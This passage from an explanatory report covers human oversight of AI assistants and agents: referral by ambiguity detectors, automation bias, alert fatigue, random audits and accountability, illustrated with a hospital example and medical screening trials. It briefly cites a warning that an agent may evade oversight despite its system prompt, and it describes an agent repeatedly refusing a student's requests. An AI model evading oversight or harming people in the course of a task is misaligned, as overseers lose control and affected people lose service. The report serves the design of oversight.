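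Several AI agents may also need the same person's attention at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) shows that no ranking that scores each agent separately can always put the questions in the best order, because the best order depends on everything waiting. The paper's method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, it cost 18% to 31% less than three standard rules. The paper also mentions a simpler arrangement at the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, where staff can adjust the escalation thresholds of customer-service agents when the team is short-handed.

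### User, operator or specialist

The user knows what they meant, the operator can resolve a conflict with its rules, and a specialist can judge whether a mistake would be dangerous. A single prompt may need all three. When a patient asks a hospital's assistant about ibuprofen, the patient can list their medicines, the hospital decides whether the assistant may give dosing advice, and a pharmacist assesses the combination.

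An agent can often look up missing information instead of asking a person. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, examined 19,022 steps in simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. In 89.1% of them, the missing information concerned things like a reservation or the company's policy, which the agent could look up. In the other 10.9%, it concerned the customer's wishes. These shares would probably be different in a hospital, because a patient's new symptoms are not in any record.

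Their system, PROUR, writes five interpretations of what the customer wants and estimates the agent's next action under each. It then splits the uncertainty as ShaQ does for answers. If the interpretations lead to different actions, as when a customer asks for a "later" flight, PROUR asks the customer. If the goal is clear but the next action isn't, it checks the records and rules. It asks the customer first because the goal can determine which record to check.

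PROUR raised the success rate from 17.4% to 28.2% with a small model as the agent, and from 37.1% to 48.2% with a stronger one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With the small model, asking only the customer gave about 25%, and checking only the records gave about 23%. Language models played the customers, and the experiment included no operator or specialist. The results therefore support choosing the source of an answer, but not any particular division of work between people.

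Searching the records repeatedly soon stops being worthwhile. Wang, Liu and Wang give a formula for the chance that the next search succeeds after earlier ones have failed. If a fact has a 50% chance of being in the records, and a search finds half the facts that are there, the first search has a 25% chance of success, the second 17% and the third 10%. An agent can send a question to a person, keep searching while it waits, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

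Users who don't know the answer to a clarifying question can mislead the system. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users. In one case, an agent asked four of these users which year they meant. All four said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and all four attempts failed. Overall, 9% of the simulated users' answers conflicted with the task. A system should therefore check an answer against the available facts before acting on it.

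### Letting a score trigger a question

Models rarely ask clarifying questions when the decision is left to them. On the information-seeking tasks in PersonaCUABench, where users most often left requirements out, GPT-6 Astra asked one in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model exceeded 5%. A separate score could trigger these questions more often.

Using hidden states this way has had mixed results. AU-Probe raised accuracy when the researchers replaced vague questions with clear ones, but Kamiński and colleagues' conversation probes clearly helped only two of four models. Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) tried the approach on maths problems in *What Am I Missing?*. A "student" model pauses partway through a solution and drafts several questions. A probe reads the student's hidden states before and after each question and predicts the chance of a correct final answer. If the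 lowest prediction is 0.6 or less, the student sends its most promising question to a "teacher" model and rewrites the uncertain step.

The probe predicted correctness reasonably well, but the questions were as likely to make a correct solution wrong as to fix a wrong one. For a 4-billion-parameter model without extended reasoning, accuracy rose from 90.6% to 93.1% on school-level problems and fell from 86.6% to 85.6% on harder ones. In most experiments, the teacher was the same model as the student and had the same information. A pharmacist with a patient's record would have information the model lacks, so these results may understate the value of asking a person.

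Other systems base the decision on text. *CLAIM* (2026) combines the entropy of sampled answers with a language model's assessment of whether the question is complete, and another model makes the final decision. In *Scriptorium* (2026), a library search platform, a language model assigns each request to one of several specialised agents and generates a confidence score. If the score is below 0.7, the system lists the agents and asks the user to choose.

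### What the reviewer should receive

A reviewer who receives only a prompt and a score of 0.32 has to find the problem again. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on software agents, recommends presenting the competing interpretations and the consequences of each, and asking only questions whose answers could change the decision. For the ibuprofen prompt, a pharmacist might receive:

- **Readings:** a healthy adult, who can usually take the standard dose, or someone with an ulcer, on blood thinners or in late pregnancy, who usually shouldn't.
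- **Already checked:** the patient's record, which lists no current medicines and was last updated two years ago.
- **Draft answer:** the standard adult dose, with no warning.
- **Question:** may the assistant send this with a warning, or should it first ask about other medicines?

When two instructions conflict, the referral should quote both, identify the source of each and show which one the draft followed. Wang, Liu and Wang give two examples of questions a person could answer in seconds. One coding agent asks which time zone defines a business day in a sales report, and another asks whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount.

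Models don't yet write such questions reliably. Of the 609 questions that agents asked in PersonaCUABench, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out and 53% were about one the user had already stated. Before a question reaches a reviewer, an operator could have a second model check that the prompt doesn't already answer it.

If nobody is available to review a prompt, *Reality Is the Final Verifier* advises limiting the agent to actions it can undo. For example, an assistant could draft a reply without sending it. The paper also recommends sending a reviewer any case unlike those people have already judged, such as the first four-figure refund after thousands below $100. The request for that refund might be clear, in which case an ambiguity detector would not flag it.

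### Products and measured referral rates

At least one commercial tool scores prompts for this purpose. Comet's *Prompt Uncertainty* describes a judge that uses a language model, GPT-5 nano by default, to look for missing context and conflicting instructions. The judge returns a score and a written reason, which Comet suggests using to request clarification, send the prompt to a person or pass it to more capable models. Comet's example is a request to summarise a 200-page legal agreement in one bullet point with no omissions.

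The judge reads only text, so it works with closed models. The judge's stated reason could give a reviewer a useful starting point. But the score is a whole number from 0 to 10, which is too coarse for a referral threshold of 0.05 unless the operator first measures how often prompts at each score have a problem. Comet's guide gives no recall or false-alarm rate.

The closest measurements of how often such systems refer cases to people come from text and image classification. In *Where Prompting Hits the Wall*, Liu, Gao and Shi had two models from different companies label each item. If the models disagreed or gave an invalid label, a stronger model labelled the item twice, and if its two answers didn't settle the label, the item went to a person. Across seven datasets, the stronger model settled 3.3% to 29.2% of the items that needed no human correction, and people received 0.1% to 3.8% of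 all items.

At those rates, people would see between 10 and 380 of the hospital's 10,000 prompts, compared with 1,400 in the worked example. Referrals helped somewhat on a set of news articles, where about 2% of the items went to a person. Replacing the human corrections with the stronger model's labels lowered the F1 score from 0.7855 to 0.7716.

A system can refer few items to people even when many more need review. On a set of online comments labelled by emotion, people saw less than 2% of the items, yet the F1 score was only about 0.34. An item usually reached a person only if the stronger model gave it different labels on different runs. The researchers ran that model with almost no randomness, so two runs could easily give the same wrong label. An ambiguous prompt could also go unreferred if every model interpreted it the same way.

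## How well people judge referred cases

The referral rule for the hospital relies on the assumption that a reviewer fixes 80% of the problems they see. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of AI checks on US food-assistance payments, makes the same assumption. Neither bases it on observations of reviewers, and studies that observed reviewers have found much lower rates in some settings. Most of these studies are from medicine, where physicians judged a language model's answers or radiologists read images that software had sorted. They show how people respond to a machine's advice and warnings, but they are only indirect evidence of how well people would interpret an ambiguous prompt.

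### What a review adds

Physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted, and they caught omissions about as often as false statements. These results come from a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). If the hospital's reviewers fixed 30% of problems instead of 80%, reading the 1,400 flagged prompts would still cost $2,800 a day but would prevent $6,750 of harm rather than $18,000.

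A reviewer's failure to correct an error can do more damage than a missed flag. In one design in the SNAP simulation, staff also carry out ordinary reviews, but only of unflagged cases. They may still find an error that the software missed, but nobody checks a flagged case again after a reviewer has failed to correct it. A hospital that audits a random sample of unflagged prompts should therefore also audit some reviewed ones.

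Reviewers can also reject a good answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, an assistant that searches medical texts and cites its sources, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

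That is a clear benefit to the physicians. For referral, though, the relevant comparison is between the model's answer with a review and the same answer without one. The published counts make it possible to work this out:

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 577 | 67 |
| Wrong | 92 | 31 | 61 |
| All | 736 | 608 | 128 |

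CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time, about five percentage points more often than the physicians who had seen its answers. The physicians gave the right answer in 34% of the cases CORA got wrong, and a wrong answer in 10% of the cases it got right. The test may overstate the model's accuracy, because the questions came from public exam collections that could have been in its training data. A pharmacist with a patient's record would also have information that the model doesn't.

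The referral rule can allow for spoiled answers. If h is the chance that a reviewer makes a sound answer wrong, and a spoiled answer costs as much as a missed problem, referral is worthwhile when

p × r × M > C + (1 − p) × h × M

With this experiment's rates (r = 0.337 and h = 0.104) and the hospital's costs of $2 per review and $50 per miss, the threshold rises from 5% to about 33%. Since 32% of the hospital's flags are right, reviewing them would roughly break even. The hospital's own rates could be much better or worse, so it needs to measure both r and h.

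### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial on this bias, run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

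Physicians offered error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. The graders didn't know which group a physician was in. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Only half of the recommendations in the flawed-advice group contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. NEJM Clinician adds that about 70% of the participants consulted the model, so some avoided the errors by not looking at the advice. The trial had no group without advice, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

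People seem more likely to accept a wrong answer when evidence appears to support it. In 48 decisions in Chanda and colleagues' experiment, a physician started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they saw no citation supporting CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a citation did. These are small numbers, and the physicians rated the citations themselves, so a persuasive answer could have influenced both the rating and the decision. Still, a referral that includes a draft answer with a plausible source could lead a pharmacist to accept the draft's assumption about the patient. The pharmacist could instead choose an interpretation of the prompt before seeing the draft.

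The size of the effect depends on which cases researchers count. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 are all the assessments made with AI support, including those where the advice was right, so the 7% is not comparable with the 15 of 23 physicians who gave up a correct answer. Correct advice fixed a wrong judgement 29 times, so experts who changed their judgement went from right to wrong slightly more often than from wrong to right.

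Warning people that an AI may be wrong can help them judge its recommendations. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians judged six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, beside each recommendation, a colour-coded (traffic-light) accuracy rating averaged from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians who didn't see this information (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

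The rating worked much like a flag, since it indicated which outputs to examine more closely. But it applied to answers rather than prompts, and came from other models rather than ChatGPT's hidden states. The physicians also saw both cues together, so the trial can't show how much the rating contributed on its own.

Other ways of showing uncertainty may discourage checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual tokens made users agree with the AI more often. Marking it on relations within the response lowered users' confidence in their own answers and made them less likely to search the internet or open the links provided. A hospital should therefore test the display its reviewers will use and check whether they still open the patient's record.

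### When a model hands over a decision

Calculations about referral usually assume that people judge referred cases as well as they would have without any AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these, and decided which treatments to give.

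Each clinician judged three cases alone and six with an AI that estimated the likelihood of each condition. For a random half of the clinicians, the system hid its wrong estimates and displayed the message "the model defers to you". The results below cover only the conditions that the AI got wrong or would have handed over:

| Measure | No AI | AI estimate shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
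| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferral removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. When the AI gave no estimate for a condition, clinicians may have taken that as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. Or the estimates still on the screen may have drawn their attention to the other conditions. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test that difference properly.

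The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the decline from the first column, but not the difference between the other two, because the researchers assigned those groups at random. The system used the known diagnoses to decide which estimates to hide, and about 11% of the hidden estimates were correct. A real detector would make many more mistakes, and the clinicians might respond differently.

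The ibuprofen referral has a similar risk. If the referral lists ulcers, blood thinners and pregnancy as possible problems, a pharmacist may overlook kidney disease because it isn't on the list. The hospital could ask reviewers to name any other problem before they approve the draft.

### Alert fatigue

People who receive many false warnings may begin to ignore all warnings, which is called alert fatigue. This is a risk in the hospital example, where about two in three flags are false. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, a field study of warnings that experts can override. The study covered 461,818 women in Germany's breast screening programme between July 2021 and February 2023.

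Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In PRAIM, a radiologist who used the AI software first judged the image without seeing an alert. If the radiologist found nothing suspicious but the AI rated the image highly suspicious, the software displayed an alert and marked the area. The radiologist then accepted or rejected the suggestion.

Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and rejected 1,156 (52%). The 1,077 they accepted led to 541 recalls for further tests and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say radiologists would have missed these cancers without the alerts, although the second reader might have caught some. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts were right, so a high rejection rate doesn't by itself show that people are ignoring good warnings.

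Only 9% of the alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, yet radiologists acted on almost half. They spent a median of 99 seconds on images that triggered an alert and 30 seconds on images that the AI left unclassified. One reason may be that alerts were rare, about one in 117 examinations in the AI group. This suggests that experts will take low-precision warnings seriously if they are rare and a mistake would be grave. To measure alert fatigue, researchers would have to track whether each radiologist's response to alerts changed after a run of false ones.

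### Trust in unflagged cases

The same software marked about 57% of examinations as "normal". A person who sees that label, or sees no flag, may look less carefully. Radiologists in PRAIM spent a median of 16 seconds on images with the label, about half the time they spent on unclassified ones. This is weak evidence of over-trust, because images with no signs of cancer are probably quicker to read anyway.

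A comparison with the control group tells more. The AI also classified the images that radiologists read without its software. Among images classified as normal, the published counts imply these rates:

| Images the AI classified as normal | Read with the AI software | Read without it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a conference of radiologists | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 (13 per 100,000) | 25 (23 per 100,000) |

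The label may have made radiologists less careful, which would explain the lower cancer rate in the first column. But they sent just as many of these images for discussion, which counts against that explanation. There were also few cancers, and radiologists chose when to use the software. Some used it mainly for the images it had labelled normal, then switched to another program for the rest.

In cancer screening, relying on the software's "normal" label might lower detection only slightly. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the images labelled normal. The cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than with standard reading, compared with 17.6% higher when radiologists read everything, and the reading workload would have fallen by more than half. A hospital can't assume that relying on labels would work as well for prompts,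 because ambiguity detectors have been tested much less than the screening software. The software's makers set its thresholds on data representative of German screening, and the hospital would have to set its detector's thresholds on data representative of its own prompts.

### Giving some mammograms a second reader

The Swedish MASAI trial tested the use of AI to set how many radiologists read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published its final results in *The Lancet* as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10.

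*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the reading workload fell by 44.2% and that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. The researchers also counted interval cancers, which Gommers and colleagues define as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it.

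With about 53,000 women in each group, those rates amount to roughly 82 and 93 cancers. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that this 12% reduction was not statistically significant. The result does support the trial's main aim of showing that the new arrangement was not meaningfully worse. Sensitivity, the equivalent of recall for a detector, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

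MASAI is good evidence that software can direct scarce expert attention without more cancers going undetected. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from choosing the right images for a second reader, because the AI also supported radiologists as they read. Every image still had at least one human reader, whereas an unflagged prompt would go straight to the user. England launched a larger trial in November 2026, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

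### Later diagnoses and unknown intentions

Researchers can check a radiologist's screening decision against later diagnoses, because a cancer that screening didn't detect will often be diagnosed within a few years. Even this is an imperfect test of the radiologist. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists look again at the earlier images of 119 women with interval cancers. In 82 of them (69%), the radiologists found no visible abnormality, even in retrospect, so the original radiologist had probably not overlooked anything.

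A reviewer's reading of an ambiguous prompt may never get a comparable check. If a reviewer decides that "the Giants" means the football team, only a complaint from the user would reveal that they meant the baseball team. Other decisions are easier to verify. An operator can say which of its two instructions should have taken priority, and a pharmacist's decision about ibuprofen may show up later in the patient's record.

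A hospital could measure its reviewers' accuracy by asking a sample of users, soon after they write a prompt, what they meant. It could also have people write prompts for a recorded purpose and add them to the review queue. Reviewers' choices could then be checked against a known right answer, as with the planted errors in the medical trials.

Agreement between reviewers is easier to measure but means less. Suppose that two pharmacists each sort the same 100 flagged prompts into "send the draft" and "ask the user first". Each chooses "send the draft" 80 times, and they agree on 74 prompts. If they had chosen at random with the same frequencies, they would have agreed on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of prompts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

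κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.19

On a chance-corrected scale, 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, so a raw agreement of 74% is much less impressive than it sounds. Low agreement between reviewers would not be surprising, since AmbigQA's annotators often disagreed about whether a question was ambiguous. Reviewers who agree can still be wrong about what the user meant. In Chanda and colleagues' study, CORA's answer was wrong 7% of the time even when at least two of three physicians thought a citation supported it.

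None of these medical trials covers the whole process, from a signal inside a language model to a person's decision about an ambiguous or conflicting prompt. The traffic-light trial comes closest to covering the human part of this process. On the prompt side, the management experts in Ozturk Birim and colleagues' study worked on tasks that the researchers had written, so there was no user whose intention they could get right or wrong.

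### Does review fail under repetition?

In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, told the technology news site *The Register* that human review of AI agents isn't necessarily the gold standard. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) quotes him as saying that "humans are not terribly consistent". He said people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions do this well at first, then acceptably, and soon poorly. He compared them to emergency room staff who stop responding to alarms after too many false ones.

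Brandwine would rather hold a named person responsible for everything an agent does. Amazon gives each agent its own identity in the activity logs, restricts its permissions and adds automated safeguards. According to The Next Web's report on the same interview, Google, Microsoft and IBM agree with his criticism of human review. Amazon also sells services for running agents, as Hembree points out, and customers can run more agents if nobody has to approve each step.

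Amazon still uses review in its own work. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes an incident that cost Amazon orders and involved advice an AI agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon responded by having senior engineers do additional reviews of changes made with AI.

The mammography studies are the best evidence against the strongest version of Brandwine's claim. Screening radiologists read hundreds of images a week, nearly all of them normal, yet an alert to look again led to 204 cancer diagnoses in PRAIM. Repetition alone evidently doesn't make expert review worthless. But these radiologists have years of training and often a colleague who reads the same image, which someone approving an agent's actions may not have.

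The trials with language models can't show whether reviewers' work deteriorates during a shift, because they gave each physician only 6 to 16 cases. If nine people shared the hospital's 1,400 daily flags, each would judge about 155 prompts a day. To test for deterioration, the hospital could spread prompts with known answers through each shift and compare reviewers' accuracy on them in the first and last hours.

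## Referral by detector compared with direct human oversight

Without a detector, the hospital's pharmacists could oversee its assistant by reading every answer, approving only certain kinds, checking a random sample, or reviewing the assistant's standing instructions before patients start using it. A good detector finds far more ambiguous prompts per hour of work than reading at random, but it misses some errors that a pharmacist would notice at once, so the hospital would probably do best to combine it with direct oversight.

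### Four forms of direct oversight

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) classifies human involvement by its causal role. A person is a "gate" if the system can't produce a result without them, and a "switch" if the system produces results on its own but the person can stop or change those results.

Pharmacists who read and release every answer are a gate for the whole service, while those who approve only certain actions, such as a change of dose, are a gate just for those actions. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route.

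A random audit usually happens after the system has delivered its answers, so it can correct only the system's later behaviour. If the hospital held back the answers until the auditors had finished, Baum and Laux would treat the audit as live oversight with a delay. People can also set limits before the system runs, for example by reviewing its standing instructions, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory oversight. It differs from ordinary design because the overseer later inspects how the system behaved and revises the limits.

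Under referral by detector, a reviewer must approve flagged prompts before they proceed but plays no part in handling the others. Whoever sets the threshold decides in advance which prompts will be flagged. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) includes uncertainty thresholds among the conditions that an overseer can set beforehand for bringing in a person.

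Including a person in the process doesn't guarantee real oversight. By Baum and Laux's definition, overseers must be prepared to monitor the system and able to step in, but they needn't take part in every decision. Someone who clicks "approve" on every answer without judging it isn't an overseer, even if every answer needs their approval.

### One day at the hospital

Suppose that 400 of the hospital's 10,000 daily prompts ask about a dose, an audit covers 300 prompts, and ambiguity is as common in both groups as elsewhere. Each review still takes three minutes and costs $2.

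| Arrangement | Prompts a person reads | Ambiguous prompts among them | Cost per day | Who waits for a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading every case | 10,000 | 500 | $20,000 | Everyone |
| Approving answers about doses | 400 | 20 | $800 | People who ask about doses |
| Random audit | 300 | 15 | $600 | Nobody |
| Reviewing standing instructions | 0 | 0 | Staff time at each revision | Nobody |
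| Referral by detector | 1,400 | 450 | $2,800 | The 14% of people whose prompts the detector flags |

Reading every case would take about 63 people, each handling 160 prompts a day. Only this arrangement gives reviewers a chance to catch every kind of error before delivery, although they would miss some.

The arrangements that need less staff time miss different errors. Reviewers who approve only answers about doses won't catch bad advice about a rash. A random audit misses nearly all of the day's errors, but every kind of error is equally likely to be sampled. People who review the standing instructions can't foresee what a patient will leave out. Referral lets through 50 ambiguous prompts, along with any clear prompt that the model answers wrongly.

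### The case for a detector

The hospital's reviewers would find about 70 ambiguous prompts in a random sample of 1,400, but they find 450 when they review the same number of prompts flagged by the detector. This advantage shrinks quickly with a worse detector. At a false-alarm rate of 45%, the highest in ELCD's tests, flagged prompts would be less than twice as likely to be ambiguous as random ones.

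A detector can also find a conflict that isn't visible in the answer. GPT-4o almost never mentioned the contradictions in the ConInstruct prompts. An auditor who read only the finished email would see five sentences and have no reason to look for an instruction to write ten. An auditor who also read the prompt could find the contradiction, but might have to compare every message with a system prompt several pages long. A second model can make that comparison with one extra reply per prompt.

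Human review of every step is even less practical for agents. Baum and colleagues describe an agent that sorts, answers and declines dozens of emails an hour for a research leader. If she approved each action, she would lose most of the time the agent was meant to save. If she looked only at weekly totals, she might not notice that it had repeatedly turned down a student's requests for supervision. She can avoid both problems by deciding in advance which messages need her attention. A detector that scores each message separately wouldn't be enough, however, because each request may be clear and the harm appears only in the pattern of refusals.

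### The case for direct oversight

An ambiguity detector can work as intended and still miss a clear question that rests on a false premise. For example, a patient might write, "I'm 34 weeks pregnant, healthy and on no other medicines. Since ibuprofen is the safest painkiller in late pregnancy, how often can I take 400 mg?" The question is detailed and has one reading, but doctors usually advise against ibuprofen at that stage. Liu and colleagues trained AU-Probe only to separate clear questions from vague ones, so it would probably give this question a low score. The model may correct the mistake, but if it doesn't, the detector will let the answer through. A pharmacist who reads the message has a good chance of noticing the false premise.

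A detector may also consistently miss one kind of prompt, such as long messages that leave out a vital detail. Random selection gives those messages the same chance of review as any others.

Direct oversight also doesn't depend on the model's internal signals. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) warns that an agent may evade oversight even when its system prompt forbids this, and concludes that oversight needs external constraints as well as instructions. For instance, a hospital could program its ordering software to reject any prescription without a pharmacist's signature. That rule would still work after a model update, whereas the hospital would have to retest a probe.

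The arguments for direct human oversight are strongest where errors are serious and the risky actions are easy to list. They are weaker for having people read every case, because physicians in one experiment caught only a quarter to a third of planted errors. A team of 63 people could release thousands of answers a day and still miss many false premises.

### Combining the two

The hospital can start with a fixed rule that sends all 400 answers about doses to a pharmacist, whatever the detector's score. If the detector flags 14% of these prompts, as it does overall, 56 would have gone to a person anyway, so the rule adds 344 reviews. Only about two of those 344 prompts would be ambiguous. The extra reviews cost $688, or about $344 for each ambiguous prompt they find. If reviewers fix 80% of the problems they see, each fix costs about $430. Counting only ambiguity, the extra reviews are worth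 their cost only if missing a problem with a dose costs more than that. But the rule also covers false premises and wrong calculations, so it could be worthwhile even if a missed problem costs less.

The detector then ranks the other 9,600 prompts, and reviewers read those above the threshold. Someone also checks 300 random prompts from the remainder. This makes 2,044 reviews a day, or about 102 hours of work split among 13 people. It costs about $4,100 a day, roughly a fifth of the cost of reading everything.

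The random sample is the only part of this arrangement that measures what the detector misses. Leaving the rule about doses aside, suppose auditors check 300 of the 8,600 unflagged prompts and find no ambiguous ones. If the true share of misses were q, the chance of such a clean sample would be

(1 − q)³⁰⁰

The chance that a random sample of 300 unflagged prompts contains no misses falls to 5% when about 1% of the unflagged prompts are misses. So if the sample contains none, up to about 1% of the unflagged prompts, or 86, could still be misses at 95% confidence. In the example, 50 of the unflagged prompts are misses, and a sample of 300 would contain none of them about 17% of the time.

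An audit that finds no misses is weaker evidence of high recall when ambiguous prompts are rare. With 450 correct flags and at most 86 misses, the detector's recall is at least 84%. If only 1% of prompts were ambiguous, there would be 90 correct flags and up to 89 misses, so recall could be as low as 50%. If the audit were repeated for a week and found no misses in 2,100 checks, the upper limit would fall to about 12 misses a day.

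These limits assume that auditors recognise every miss they read. If they recognised only half, the limit for a single day would double to about 2%. A later audit also can't prevent mistakes for the patients in the sample, although the hospital can still contact them with a correction.

### Reviewing the instructions first

Some ambiguity comes from the operator's own wording. Suppose the hospital's system prompt tells the assistant to send "serious" symptoms to a nurse, and reviewers decide 60 times a day whether a symptom is serious enough. Replacing the word with clear criteria could save them three hours a day. The criteria would also help the assistant handle similar prompts that the detector misses.

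People can look for ambiguous or conflicting instructions before anyone uses the system. *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that lets online communities design their own chatbots together. A member proposes a change to the bot's instructions, others edit and test it, and the community puts it into use once members largely agree.

Botender generates concrete situations and shows how the bot would respond under the proposed wording. Members vote on the responses and discuss them. The situations are meant to expose disagreements between members and gaps between what members want and what their wording produces. Kuo and colleagues cite research in which people without AI training focused on one situation when writing instructions. The resulting wording could be too ambiguous for the model to distinguish between situations, or too narrow to handle more than a few.

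In an online experiment, participants found these situations more useful than standard test cases for spotting possible improvements and differences of opinion. Six communities on the group-chat service Discord then used Botender for five days and adapted bots to their own norms. These results are encouraging for this kind of review, but participants' opinions don't measure how many bad replies the tool prevents.

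A hospital could give its pharmacists a generated case in which a patient has had a mild rash for five days but no fever. If three of them would send the patient to a nurse and two wouldn't, the word "serious" needs a definition. After each change, the hospital should retest the earlier cases, because an edit for one situation can make the response to another worse, as Kuo and colleagues note.

### Learning from reviewers' decisions

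Once the service is running, each review can produce a label for retraining the detector. The reviewer records whether the prompt had two readings, what they were and, if known, which one the patient meant. If the hospital's instructions caused the problem, the reviewer records the sentence at fault so that the hospital can correct the system prompt.

A detector trained only on prompts it has flagged will keep missing the same kinds of ambiguous prompts. In one day, reviewers label 450 flagged prompts as ambiguous and 950 as sound. Ambiguous prompts make up 32% of this set but only 5% of the hospital's traffic, so a detector trained on it would tend to give scores that are too high. The set also leaves out the 50 ambiguous prompts the detector missed, so recall measured on these labels alone would be 100%, when it is really 90%.

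Treating every unflagged prompt as sound would be worse, because the 50 misses would enter the training data with the wrong label and training would lower the scores of similar prompts further. If most of the misses were long messages from patients who forgot to mention a medicine, the new detector could be even less likely to flag such messages.

The random audit corrects the recall estimate. Each of the 300 audited prompts represents about 29 of the 8,600 unflagged ones. Over ten days, auditors might find 17 misses in 3,000 prompts, which implies about 490 misses in all, or 49 a day. The estimated recall is then 450 / (450 + 49), or 90%, which matches the true figure. The hospital can use the same weights in training, counting each flagged prompt once and each audited prompt 29 times.

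However, one wrong label in the audit then counts as much as 29 among the flagged prompts. The hospital could reduce this problem by auditing more of the prompts just below the threshold, where misses are likely to be more common, and giving each a smaller weight. It could also mix audited prompts into the ordinary queue and hide the scores, so that reviewers don't call a prompt ambiguous just because the detector flagged it.

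### Who answers for a missed case

If a pharmacist reads and releases a harmful answer, the patient knows whom to ask for an explanation. But a pharmacist who handles 160 prompts a day may deserve little of the blame, and the manager who set that workload may deserve more. With referral by detector, nobody at the hospital has seen the unflagged answers.

Baum and colleagues distinguish owing an explanation from deserving blame. In their account, a person who sets an agent's limits owes an explanation for harm that their role required them to guard against, even if they did nothing wrong. That person may be able to justify their decisions, or may admit a mistake and explain why blame would be unfair.

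The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can't be answerable for something they had no opportunity to respond to when it happened. Baum and colleagues adopt Kiener's reply that the earlier chance to take precautions is enough. For an unflagged prompt, that chance came when someone chose the detector's threshold and decided how many prompts to audit. That person would owe the patient an explanation. If the detector didn't work as its supplier had promised, the supplier would owe one too, but this wouldn't reduce the hospital's obligation.

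Baum and colleagues limit their account to one person supervising one or more agents, and say that applying it to institutions needs further work. A hospital could partly address this problem by naming the person responsible for the threshold, much as Brandwine wants a named person to answer for each agent at Amazon. It would also be sensible to name someone responsible for a random audit or a set of standing instructions, where no reviewer approves individual answers either.

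### What Article 14 requires

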